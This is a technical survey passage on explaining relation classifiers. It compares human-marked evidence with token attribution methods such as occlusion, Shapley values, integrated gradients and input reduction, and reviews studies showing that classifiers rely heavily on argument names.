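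Klöser and colleagues collected extents from people by showing annotators only the arguments, then revealing more words until the annotator was sure of the relation or gave up. They did not ask annotators to imagine extensions. They first revealed the words that depend grammatically on the arguments, then the verbs on the grammatical path between the arguments, then everything else between them, and finally the rest of the sentence. They chose this method because they expected people who had already read and understood the whole sentence to mark too little of it.

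The method also has limitations. Annotators could not skip a word, so an extent may include words they did not need. They also chose among a model's three highest-ranked labels instead of all 18, and may have stopped sooner because they had fewer alternatives to rule out. Klöser and colleagues assume that these simplifications did not significantly bias the annotations.

### How ACE's syntactic extents differ

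ACE's own annotators had marked a syntactic extent for every relation, a stretch of text that depends on the grammatical construction. In "Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's chief scientist", the syntactic extent is the possessive phrase "Microsoft's chief scientist", which is about as short as a semantic extent would be. For a relation expressed by a verb, the syntactic extent is always the entire sentence. In the NBC example it includes "had previously", and in "George Bush traveled to France on Thursday for a summit" it includes the day and the summit, neither of which a reader needs in order to see that Bush was in France.

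ACE's extents were this broad because ACE also attached dates to relations, and annotators could use a date only if it lay within the extent. A syntactic extent is therefore a poor model for a minimal explanation, although it normally contains one.

Another part of the ACE guidelines, the "Reasonable Reader Rule", comes closer to the semantic extent. Under this rule, annotators tag a relation only if every reasonable interpretation of the sentence includes it. Klöser and colleagues apply a similar idea to fragments, but consider possible completions instead of interpretations.

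### Sufficient evidence and complete evidence

A text can support the same relation in more than one way. In the invented sentence "Ann and her husband, Tom, celebrated their wedding anniversary," the words "Ann and her husband, Tom" are enough to show that the two are married, and so are "Ann … Tom … celebrated their wedding anniversary". A person asked to mark a semantic extent could choose either, and the two extents would share no important words except the arguments, "Ann" and "Tom".

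In *Did the Models Understand Documents?*, Chen, Chen and Zhou (2023) tried to find all the words people use to infer each relation in a set of documents from DocRED, whose original annotators had marked only supporting sentences. After one annotator marked the words, the next checked the document with those words masked. If the relation could still be inferred, that annotator marked more words, and the checks continued until a round added none. The resulting dataset, DocRED-HWE (human-annotated word-level evidence), has 27,732 evidence words for 7,342 relations, an average of just under four words each.

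In the sentence about Ann and Tom, masking "her husband" still leaves the wedding anniversary as evidence, so the DocRED-HWE rule would require the second annotator to mark both. The semantic extent needs only one of them.

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets with human-written or human-marked explanations, call these properties sufficiency and comprehensiveness. For a text s, a relation r and a set of marked words M, one can write them as

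$$\text{sufficient: } D(M) = r \qquad\qquad \text{comprehensive: } D(s \setminus M) \neq r$$

where s ∖ M is the text without the marked words. One of their examples is a film review that calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the reviewer won't waste more words on it. Marking the two quoted words is sufficient for the label "negative" but not comprehensive, because the refusal to write more is also negative. They note that the usual instructions to annotators encourage short, sufficient highlights, not comprehensive ones.

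Comprehensive evidence is not necessarily sufficient. For example, inferring that the Riddarhuset is in Sweden takes two steps, from the building to Stockholm and from Stockholm to Sweden. If that is the only line of reasoning, masking the words that place the building in Stockholm blocks the inference. Those words alone would pass the masking check, although they contain nothing about Sweden. DocRED-HWE's annotators were told to mark every word they relied on, so they should have marked the rest of the chain, but the check would not detect an omission. The same can happen within a sentence. Masking "worked" in the NBC example is probably enough to hide the employment, but the semantic extent also contains "at".

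These differences matter when people use human evidence to judge a classifier's explanation. An explanation that marks Ann, Tom and "celebrated their wedding anniversary" seems to miss the evidence when compared with the semantic extent "Ann and her husband, Tom". When it is compared with the complete evidence, every marked word is justified, but the explanation looks incomplete because it omits "her husband", even though the relation is clear without those words. Complete evidence is therefore the better reference for deciding whether a marked word is evidence, but it is too demanding as a list of words that every good explanation must mark.

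Anyone who edits the text also needs the complete evidence. Changing "husband" to "brother" in Ann's sentence would leave the mention of a wedding anniversary, which still suggests a marriage. For this reason, Chen and colleagues restricted their edits to relations with a single line of reasoning.

### Pronouns and supporting sentences

In a longer text, the words that state a relation often use a pronoun for one of its arguments. Ellis accepts "He married Michelle in 1992" as justification for Barack Obama's marriage if the assessor can tell from the context that "he" is Obama. In a sample of 3,820 DocRED relations, Yao and colleagues found that 17.6% required the reader to work out such references. One article introduces the politician Dwight Tillery and says two sentences later that he holds a law degree from the University of Michigan. The annotators marked both sentences as evidence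 of where he studied, because the later one does not name him.

Chen and colleagues marked 1,521 pronouns that DocRED had overlooked. But when they corrected DocRED's supporting sentences, they removed several that they thought only named one of the entities. Removing such a sentence goes too far when a later sentence has only a pronoun, because without the name a reader cannot tie the relation to the right argument.

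Marking whole sentences keeps the grammar intact and takes less work, but it can hide the errors that an explanation should reveal. One of Chen and colleagues' examples is the gymnast Věra Čáslavská, whose Czech citizenship a reader infers from "their nation". The words that most influenced a classifier included her name, which is in the same sentence. The two sets of evidence therefore overlap when compared by sentence, even though they have no words in common.

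### What the reader already knows

Masking works only if annotators set aside what they already know. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the Second World War is "starting at" 1 September 1939. Once those two words are masked, the correct label is "no relation", because the text no longer specifies what happened on that date. Many readers would still infer the relation from memory, and only masking the war or the date would prevent this. Similarly, the names "Obama" and "the US" are enough to suggest "president of" to annotators.

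Readers still need some background knowledge, and Ellis allows them to use it to settle what a name refers to, but not to add a missing step. Suppose a text says that Mary Todd Lincoln died in Springfield, and a second sentence mentions a brewery in Springfield, Illinois. An assessor may look up whether the two Springfields are the same place. If the second sentence is missing, the assessor may not supply the fact that Springfield is in Illinois.

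Some inferences fall between these cases. Yao and colleagues told annotators not to rely on external world knowledge, but 16.6% of the relations in their sample required common sense. One article reports that the French king gave Adelaide to William Busac in marriage and that the couple had four children, so the reader infers that they were spouses. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Annotation Guidelines for Relation Detection and Characterization (RDC)* (2002), an earlier version of the ACE rules, classed relations with explicit textual evidence separately from those a reader must infer from context. An explanation of an inferred relation can mark the facts the inference starts from, but no word in the text corresponds to the inference itself.

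### Relations that no word names

In Ed's case one word, "born", carries the relation, but annotators do not mark such a word for relations. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Annotation Tasks and Specifications*, they mark a trigger for each event, the word that most clearly expresses it. For relations they record a syntactic class and extent instead, and the 2005 guidelines state that relations have no anchor in the text.

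In "New York police", the relation between the police and the city comes from placing one noun before the other. In a reporter's sign-off, "Jane Clayson, ABC News, South Lake Tahoe", the audience uses the order of the names and a broadcasting convention to work out who employs her and where she is. A token-level explanation can mark the names and perhaps the commas, but not the order or the convention.

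This makes spurious cues harder to identify. In the sentence about Ed, an explanation that marks only the arguments leaves out the words that express the relation, but in the sign-off, "Jane Clayson" and "ABC News" may be the only relevant words. Marking just those two names would also fit a classifier that merely remembers who works for ABC News. Readers have to check how a sentence expresses the relation before treating an explanation that marks only the arguments as a sign that the classifier relies on spurious cues.

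An explanation of a "no relation" label has even fewer words to mark. In the sentence about Ed, no word denies that John was born in 1561. One could mark "Ed was born" to show whose birth it is, but a sentence about the weather would have no comparable words. Klöser and colleagues leave the label out, and DocRED-HWE records evidence only for relations that hold. The requirements in this section therefore apply to predicted relations and give little guidance for the "no relation" examples that make up most of TACRED.

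### The reader and the model as deciders

In all the requirements so far, the decider D is a competent reader. Researchers also test sufficiency and comprehensiveness with a model as the decider, giving it only the marked words or only the remaining words and recording how its prediction changes. The results can differ sharply from a reader's. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports that words marked by people are not necessarily sufficient or comprehensive for a model. In five of six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for simpler classifiers, although RoBERTa was more accurate.

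A model can fail to predict the label from the marked words alone even when they are good evidence for it, either because it relied on something else or because a few isolated words look unlike its training data. The semantic standard lets a reader judge whether the marked text supports the label, but not whether the model used that text.

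## How token-level explanations are computed, and what they cannot represent

Most methods for finding out which words mattered to a classifier run it on altered versions of the sentence or trace its calculation backwards, then give each word a score or mark. In the formulas below, f(x) is the score, often a probability, that the classifier gives its predicted label for the input x.

### Removing one word at a time

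The simplest method, called occlusion or leave-one-out, removes a word and measures how far the score falls. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the importance of word xᵢ as

$$g(x_i) = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

where x₋ᵢ is the sentence without that word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives "date of birth" a probability of 0.95 for (Ed, 1561) in "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John". Without "born" the probability is 0.30, and without "son" it is 0.94. Then "born" scores 0.65 and "son" 0.01. A word gets a negative score if its removal makes the label more probable.

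A sentence of 30 words takes 30 extra runs. The gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as the numbers in a word's embedding change, gives an estimate with less computation. Multiplying each number by its gradient and adding the products estimates how much the score would change if the embedding shrank to zero. One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every word. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, it selected the same words for removal as the full calculation.

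Researchers can remove a word by deleting it, which moves all the later words forward, or by replacing it with a padding token, which keeps their positions. Either way, the classifier receives text unlike its training data, so the score may fall because the text is odd rather than because evidence is missing.

Occlusion also tests each word only with all the others present. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a film review containing "not interesting". Removing "interesting" makes the review less negative, so occlusion scores "interesting" as a negative word.

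### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the words are the players and the classifier's score is the payoff. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the formula

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

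F is the set of all the words, and S runs over every subset of F that leaves out word i. The bracket is the change in the score when word i joins the words in S. The fraction weights that change by the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i when the words are added to an empty sentence in random order. A Shapley value is therefore a word's average contribution over all possible orders.

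A sentence's Shapley values add up to the difference between the classifier's scores for the full sentence and the empty one. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have this property and two others: absent words get a value of zero, and a word's value does not fall if the classifier changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before to every subset of the other words.

A sentence of 30 words has more than a billion subsets, so researchers sample them. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP fits a linear regression to the scores of the sampled subsets, with weights that make the coefficients approximate the Shapley values. An older method, LIME, fits the same kind of regression with weights chosen by rule of thumb. In theory, the score for a subset is an average over everything that could replace the missing words. The usual approximations assume that the missing words are independent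 of the remaining words, which is rarely true in a sentence.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient taken only at the actual input can miss that input's effect on the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though increasing the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. A classifier that is already certain of its label has a similar problem, because slightly more or less evidence hardly changes the score.

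Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual input x:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here i refers to a single number in a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum over all the numbers in that embedding. The scores of all the tokens in the sentence add up to f(x) − f(x′). A computer approximates the integral with a sum, typically over 20 to 300 points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the scores add up to the difference, and to use more points if they don't.

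For text, they recommend a baseline in which every embedding is zero. No word has that embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. Chen and colleagues used this baseline to explain document-level relation classifiers. The points along the line do not correspond to words either. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) note in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* that other researchers have questioned using the method on text for this reason.

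Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even about a very simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". They had also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind to meet certain conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and prove four corrected versions. Even a correct proof of this kind shows only that a method follows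 from its conditions, not that the conditions suit a question about relations.

### Cutting the sentence down

Input reduction produces a short piece of text instead of a score for every word. It removes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the rest, and repeats this while the predicted label stays the same. Because the best first removal may make the reduction stop early, Feng and colleagues use a beam search, which follows several partly reduced versions at once. Their search considers up to five candidate words for removal at each step.

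Their reduced inputs were often absurd. For a model that answers questions about a passage, they cut "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" down to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Questions in this dataset shrank to 2.3 words on average, and people who saw the reduced questions did far worse than people who saw the originals.

Feng and colleagues argue that this happens because the models were never trained to be unsure about fragments. When they trained the question-answering model to be less certain on reduced questions, the average number of words left after reduction rose to 5.0, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. A nonsensical remainder therefore doesn't prove that the model used only those words when it read the full text.

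Klöser and colleagues applied the same procedure to relation classification, as one of two ways to find a model's semantic extent.

### Building the sentence up from the arguments

Their other procedure works in the opposite direction. As with the human annotators, it starts from the two arguments and adds their grammatical dependents, the verbs on the path between them and then the rest. After each step the classifier labels the fragment c, and the expansion stops when

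$$\hat r(c) = \hat r(s) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\hat r(c) \mid c) > \theta$$

where r̂(c) and r̂(s) are the labels it predicts for the fragment and the full sentence, and θ is a threshold. With "He had previously worked at NBC Entertainment", if the classifier confidently returns to its original label after "at", the procedure never tests "worked".

Expansion takes little compute, at most one run per added word, and its fragments look more like normal text than those left by reduction. But the researcher fixes the order in advance and always puts the arguments first, so the result cannot show that the verb would have been enough without them.

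Klöser and colleagues' reductions were longer on average than their expansions and hardly ever ended with the arguments alone, although reduction should in principle find any short fragment that expansion finds. Where the arguments alone were enough for the label, a reduction that kept more words had missed a shorter fragment, probably because the gradient-guided search discarded a useful word early on.

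### Optimising a mask

A more recent method searches for all the marks at once. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, give each word i a mask value λᵢ between 0 and 1 and blend the sentence x with uninformative padding b. They also build the complement, which keeps whatever the mask hides:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)b \qquad\qquad \tilde x^{c} = (1-\lambda)x + \lambda b$$

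For a label r, their method, MaRC, adjusts the mask by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\mathcal{L}(\tilde x, r) + \mathcal{L}(\tilde x^{c}, r) + \Omega_\lambda + \Omega_\sigma$$

where 𝓛 measures how strongly the classifier supports r, for example by the logarithm of its probability. The first term rewards a mask that keeps enough evidence for the label, and the second penalises one that leaves evidence behind in the complement. These terms correspond to sufficiency and comprehensiveness with the model as the decider. Ω_λ penalises marking too much of the text. Ω_σ encourages neighbouring words to have similar mask values, so that the marks form phrases and not scattered words.

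Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews and images. On the reviews, its marks agreed with human annotators' marks better than those from occlusion, integrated gradients or Shapley values. Part of that agreement may come from MaRC's own preference for phrases rather than from the classifier. This preference suits reviews better than relations, because the words that state a relation are often far apart, and smoothing could mark irrelevant words between them. MaRC is also slow, and can take two to three minutes to explain a BERT classifier's prediction for one input.

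### Why attention weights are a disputed substitute

A transformer's attention weights can be displayed as an explanation without any further calculation. In each layer, they determine how much the vector for one token draws on the vectors for the others. But a large weight does not show how that information affected the label's score. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that, in an older type of network with attention, a token can also influence the output by other routes, so the weights explain the output only partly. Chen and colleagues cite work in which attention to the special tokens that separate parts of the input seems to serve as a way of doing nothing.

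### When either of two cues would do

Suppose the familiar names of an executive and a company are enough for a classifier to predict "employee of", and it has also learned that "works for" expresses this relation. Let n be 1 if the familiar pair of names is present and 0 if not, and let c be 1 or 0 for the verb in the same way. The classifier predicts the label if it sees either one:

$$f = n + c - nc$$

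The last term keeps the score at 1 when both are present, as in a sentence saying that this executive works for this company.

The score stays at 1 if we remove either the names or the verb, because the one that remains is enough on its own. Occlusion therefore gives both an attribution of 0, as if neither mattered. The gradient at the full sentence gives the same result, because the derivative with respect to n is 1 − c, which is zero when the verb is present.

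For the Shapley values there are only two orders to consider. Whichever cue comes first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has an average contribution of 1/2. With integrated gradients, n and c rise together from 0 to 1, and the names receive

$$\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The verb receives the same.

This is better than two zeros, but equal halves don't show that either cue would have been enough on its own, because a classifier that requires both the names and the verb, with the score f = nc, also gets equal halves. The table compares these two classifiers with one that uses only the names.

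| | Either cue is enough | Both cues needed | Names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score f | n + c − nc | nc | n |
| Occlusion (names, verb) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley values (names, verb) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated gradients (names, verb) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| Expansion from the arguments stops at | names | names and verb | names |
| Reduction keeps | names or verb | names and verb | names |

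The scores of 1/2 also depend on treating the two names as one unit. If each name is scored separately and only the pair is familiar, both Shapley values and integrated gradients give the verb 2/3 and each name 1/6. The verb then seems to matter twice as much as the names together, even though the classifier is the same.

Expansion starts with the names and stops there, because they are enough to produce the label. It gives the same result for the classifier that does not use the verb. Reduction starts with a tie and may discard either cue, so one run could end with the names and another with the verb. MaRC should mark both cues if its length penalty is small enough, because either cue left in the complement would still produce the label.

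A classifier may therefore still use the context even when the arguments suffice for its prediction. The result of the expansion is still a useful warning, because the classifier that accepts either cue and the classifier that uses only names would both predict "employee of" for a sentence about a lawsuit between the executive and the company. To tell them apart, one has to change the names and keep the verb. If two strangers' names appeared with "works for", only the classifier that accepts either cue would label the sentence correctly.

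### When two classifiers need the same words

Redundancy makes it hard to tell how much each cue contributed. The event+type heuristic raises a different problem, because every word's score can be correct and still leave out what we want to know.

Take the pair (Ed, 1561) again. Let e, b and y be 1 when "Ed", "born" and "1561" are present and 0 when they are not. A classifier that follows the heuristic needs a person, a mention of a birth and a year. A second classifier also checks that the person is the one who was born:

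$$f_{\text{heuristic}} = e\,b\,y \qquad\qquad f_{\text{linking}} = e\,b\,y\,\ell$$

Here ℓ is 1 if the sentence connects the birth with the subject and 0 otherwise. The sentence connects the birth with Ed, so ℓ = 1 and both scores are 1.

Removing any of the three words reduces either classifier's score from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each word a value of 1 for both classifiers. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution to the score when the words are added in random order. The score stays at 0 until the last of the three is added, and each is equally likely to be last, so each gets 1/3. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists two properties of Shapley values that give the same result. Symmetry gives equal values to words with interchangeable roles, and efficiency requires the values to add up to the full score.

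For both classifiers, expansion starts with "Ed" and "1561", adds "born", and stops, and reduction leaves the same three words. The two classifiers' scores match for each of the eight ways to keep or remove these words. Any explanation calculated from those scores must therefore be the same for both classifiers, however the scores are weighted.

Integrated gradients are a partial exception because they also use points between presence and absence. If both scores follow the product e·b·y along the line, each word again gets ∫α² dα = 1/3. Two real networks could differ at the intermediate points, but we could not infer from a score of 0.40 for "born" instead of 0.33 that one network's output depended on whose birth it was.

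The classifiers differ only on (John, 1561), where ℓ is 0 and only the linking classifier rejects "date of birth". Per-token scores on one correct example therefore cannot expose the event+type heuristic, however accurate they are.

Token-level explanations leave out how the words are arranged. As Feng and colleagues point out, a heatmap suggests that the model adds up weighted words, and such a sum cannot represent who did what. Word order is the clearest example. Occlusion with padding keeps the remaining words in place, so it never tests their order. Ye and colleagues found a similar limit with question-answering models. Reordering the paragraphs often changed the answer, and they believed the cause was a bias towards certain positions, which none of the attribution methods could show.

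Real classifiers won't match these formulas exactly. A network might use the comma or "the son of" to help connect the birth with Ed, and then the explanation would give those words some of the credit. A reader who knows that "the son of" is irrelevant to Ed's birth year could mistake this for a fault and find the better classifier's explanation less convincing than the worse one's.

### Scores for pairs of words

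One response is to score pairs of words as well as single ones. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which explains models that control robots, measures the interaction between two parts of the input as

$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_S\bigl[f(S \cup \{i,j\}) - f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S \cup \{j\}) + f(S)\bigr]$$

The interaction between parts i and j is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects, averaged over different sets S of other parts. For the names and the verb, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if either cue is enough, +1 if the classifier needs both, and 0 if it looks only at the names. A negative value can indicate redundancy, so the interaction distinguishes the two classifiers that Shapley values could not. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes related extensions, including the Shapley-Taylor index, which assigns values to groups of features, and Integrated Hessians, which use second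 derivatives to do something similar for pairs.

These scores take many classifier runs to compute. In a sentence of 30 words, occlusion takes 31 runs, including one on the full sentence. Measuring the interaction of every pair takes 466 runs, even if S is always the whole rest of the sentence, and gives the reader 435 scores instead of 30. Averaging over many sets takes far more runs. *SPEX* (2025), which tries to make such calculations feasible for long inputs, notes that an earlier general framework could handle only about 20 input features.

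The extra computation does not help with Ed's birth year. The interaction between "Ed" and "born" is 1 when "1561" is present and 0 when it is absent, so it averages 1/2 for both classifiers. The formula uses the same eight scores as before, so it cannot distinguish the classifiers either.

Methods that look inside the network are not bound by this argument. Ye and colleagues calculate a score for each link between two tokens from the attention weights. For the weights A in layer l they use

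$$\text{Attr}(A_l) = A_l \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha A_l)}{\partial A_l}\,d\alpha$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. This is the idea behind integrated gradients, applied to the links between tokens instead of the tokens. It measures what the links in that layer do to the answer, which the raw weights do not. The procedure repeats the calculation for each layer and adds up the results.

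One example from Ye and colleagues resembles the problem with Ed. A model correctly answered "yes" when asked about two films that were both documentaries. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the word "documentary" in both descriptions, which suggests that the model compared them. But the model still answered "yes" when they changed one or both words to "romance". The scores for links had given those words little importance.

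They then used the explanation of the original text to predict whether such changes would alter the answers to 50 yes/no questions. The link scores predicted this correctly for 84% of the questions, compared with 72% for the best token scores and 52% for always guessing the more common outcome. Pair scores calculated by masking words were right for only 56%. On another type of question, the gap between the link scores and the token scores was much smaller, at 78% to 76%. For each method, the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the same questions they used to test it.

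It is less clear that link scores would expose the event+type heuristic. The classifier that Zhou and Chen describe predicts the label from the vectors of the two arguments, so information about the birth has to reach those vectors even if the network never checks who was born. A strong link between "born" and "Ed" therefore wouldn't show whether the network makes that check.

### Scores for phrases

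Jin and colleagues score phrases as well as words, so that a combination such as "not interesting" can have a value different from the sum of its parts. To keep a phrase's score from depending on the particular sentence, they replace the words around it with others drawn from a language model and average the results:

$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[f(p, \text{context}_k) - f(\text{padding}, \text{context}_k)\bigr]$$

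They used K = 20 samples and replaced ten neighbouring words, so each phrase required 40 runs. With a variant of this method, they extracted "a sister" followed by a person placeholder as a rule that a TACRED classifier had learned for siblings.

A phrase score alone does not show a link, because "Ed was born in 1561" gives both classifiers the same three words. Sampling new contexts might help, because some of them could make someone else, such as Ed's father, the person who was born. In those contexts, the heuristic classifier would keep its label and the linking classifier would drop it, so the average score for "born" should be lower for the linking classifier. But someone who saw only one of the two scores would not know what to compare it with.

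### Explanations for every pair in the sentence

A more direct approach is to explain the classifier's decision for each pair of arguments with suitable types. In "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John", the pairs are (Ed, 1561) and (John, 1561). If the classifier predicts "date of birth" for both and "born" gets a high score both times, it has used Ed's birth to predict a birth date for John as well.

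Here the predictions alone already reveal the error, and the explanations help to locate its cause. They rule out, for instance, that the classifier labelled (John, 1561) because of the name "John". They can also be informative when the classifier correctly rejects the second pair. Suppose it assigns the birth to John only if it sees no other candidate, so that its score for "date of birth" is

$$f = j\,b\,y\,(1-e)$$

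with j equal to 1 when "John" is present. Removing "Ed" raises the score from 0 to 1, so occlusion gives "Ed" a score of −1. The heuristic classifier would give it 0. In this case a token score does show that the two people compete for the birth. A more careful classifier would still reject John with Ed's name hidden, because the text says that it was John's son who was born, and then "Ed" would score 0 again.

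The number of runs grows with the number of pairs. A sentence with three people and two years has six person-year pairs, so occlusion on 30 words takes 186 runs, still fewer than it takes to score all the word interactions for one pair. Finding suitable sentences is harder. Many have no second pair of the same types, and on those the heuristic and the linking classifier may behave identically. Someone would have to add another person or date and check that the classifier could plausibly confuse it with the original.

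## What token-level explanations have revealed about relation classifiers

Two studies from 2023 compared the words relation classifiers depend on with the words people need. Klöser and colleagues used single sentences from ACE 05, and Chen and colleagues used longer passages from DocRED. Both groups concluded that the classifiers depend heavily on the arguments and too little on the text that states the relation. The explanations suggested this, but the best evidence came from editing the text and checking whether the prediction changed.

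### How much of a sentence people need

Klöser and colleagues asked two annotators to find the semantic extents of 220 test examples by revealing words step by step, starting from the arguments. A construction close to the arguments, such as a possessive, expresses the relation in half of the examples, and a verb or something looser expresses it in the rest.

The two annotators had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.78 against the corpus labels. Their agreement with each other was 0.776 on the relation but only 0.416 on the stage at which they stopped revealing words. Agreement rose to 0.637 when the comparison was only whether they had needed more than the arguments and their grammatical dependents. The amount of text the annotators revealed is therefore a rough standard for comparison. It averaged 5.2 tokens for both annotators but varied a lot, partly because some arguments have long dependents that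 the annotators had to reveal before they reached the verb.

The annotators could seldom name the relation from the arguments alone. The arguments' dependents were usually enough for possessives and similar constructions, but the annotators often needed more of the sentence when a verb expressed the relation.

### How much RoBERTa needs

On the full test set, RoBERTa-base had an F1 of 0.83 and RoBERTa-large 0.86, about as good as the better annotator. These scores weight every example equally. Weighting every relation equally instead lowers the base model's score to 0.68, because the model never recognises two of the rarer relations, sports affiliation and ownership.

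Klöser and colleagues then applied their expansion from the arguments to the base version. It often stopped at the first step because RoBERTa already confidently predicted the same label as it did for the full sentence.

| Test examples | Mean confidence | F1, examples equal | F1, relations equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Arguments alone were enough | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
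| More words needed | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Every word needed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The averages in the table suggest that the arguments were enough for about half of the examples. If p is the share of such examples, the scores give 0.86p + 0.77(1 − p) ≈ 0.82, so p is a little over one half. The confidence column gives one half.

RoBERTa was also more accurate on these examples than on the others. The arguments predict the label in this corpus, so relying on them raises an ordinary test score.

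Deciding from the arguments is sometimes reasonable, since many arguments in ACE are common nouns, and a word like "wife" reveals much about the relation. But the annotators saw the same words and usually wanted more evidence. They also had only three labels to choose from, so the real gap between people and RoBERTa may be wider.

Part of the gap comes from the set-up. An annotator who was unsure could reveal another word or decline to answer, while the classifier had to spread its probability over the 18 relations, with no option for "cannot tell". Klöser and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the classifier overconfident about fragments.

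### Keeping the arguments and changing the relation

Klöser and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa ignored the context when given the whole sentence. They took 12 argument pairs that had been enough on their own to identify the relation and 12 that had not. ChatGPT rewrote the text around each pair to state a different relation, producing 120 new sentences per group. RoBERTa's prediction changed for 41% of the sentences in the first group and 84% in the second.

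The 43-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even though twelve pairs is a small sample. The reported spreads are 31 and 20 points. If these are standard deviations across the pairs, as they probably are given their size, the difference has a standard error of about 11 points.

The 41% is as important as the gap because it shows that RoBERTa used the context for some of these pairs, even though the arguments alone were enough for it to reach the original label. A classifier that used only the arguments would never have changed its prediction. The expansion could not show this because it stops once the arguments are enough.

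The other 59% are harder to interpret, because Klöser and colleagues describe no check that ChatGPT's sentences stated a new relation. Some pairs are hard to rewrite that way. If the arguments are "his" and "wife" in "his wife", nearly any sentence that keeps the phrase still states a family relation, and RoBERTa would be right not to change its answer. Such pairs are probably more common in the first group, since the arguments there carry so much information. The scoring can also overstate RoBERTa's success, because any change of label counts, even to another wrong label.

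Input reduction would not have raised the suspicion, because it nearly always left some context words as well. Someone who looked only at the reductions might have concluded that RoBERTa needed those words.

All of this comes from one corpus, many of whose texts are about the war in Iraq. Names from that war may predict relations unusually well, and Klöser and colleagues warn of geopolitical bias.

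### What integrated gradients highlighted in documents

Chen and colleagues used a more detailed human reference, the words that annotators had marked as evidence in the 699 documents of DocRED-HWE. At least 45% of the relations in this dataset require reading more than one sentence. The team used integrated gradients to explain the predictions of two document-level classifiers: ATLOP, a transformer, and DocuNet, which also builds a graph of the entities. For each predicted relation, they collected the five words with the highest attribution scores.

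Most of these were tokens that no person would cite as evidence, often names, full stops and the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of the input. Scores also depended on a token's position in the document, although the evidence people cited was spread almost evenly across it.

Chen and colleagues attribute the punctuation to how language models are pretrained. Full stops and common function words occur in nearly every training text, regardless of topic. A network trained only on sampled text may therefore learn to associate them with the rarer words that carry the meaning, even though neither causes the other. They call this argument a proof, but it depends on an assumed causal diagram, and they report no experiment that varies the sampling.

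They also gave the classifiers only the two argument names with the top-scoring words between them. With the names alone, F1 was 53%, about 85% of the score on full documents, and it fell when they added the highest-scoring words. The names-only result does not depend on integrated gradients.

### Removing or reversing the evidence

Chen and colleagues used the human evidence to run three more direct tests. In the first, they masked all the evidence words for a relation, so that a reader could no longer infer it. In the second, they replaced one evidence word with its antonym or added "not" after a form of "be". In the third, they replaced one evidence word with a synonym. The table gives the share of predicted relations that stayed the same. A classifier that relied on the same evidence as people would score close to 0% in the first two columns and 100% in the third.

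| Classifier | Evidence masked | Antonym | Synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLOP (BERT) | 79.4% | 90.4% | 93.5% |
| ATLOP (RoBERTa) | 83.0% | 90.4% | 96.0% |
| DocuNet | 83.2% | 91.5% | 97.2% |
| SSAN | 85.5% | 91.2% | 98.3% |
| EIDER | 85.4% | 92.8% | 97.9% |
| KD | 88.7% | 95.5% | 98.7% |

For example, when the researchers changed "starting at" to "ending at" in the passage about the Second World War, a classifier still predicted that 1 September 1939 was the war's start date.

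At least 79% of predictions stayed the same when words were masked. Masking makes the text unnatural, but unnatural input would normally change a classifier's predictions, so it is unlikely to explain why most stayed the same. It may explain some of the changes that did occur.

A better objection is that BERT and RoBERTa, which learned to fill in masked words during pretraining, might reconstruct "starting at" when given a war, a gap and a date. The prediction would still rest on what usually connects such names rather than on what the document says.

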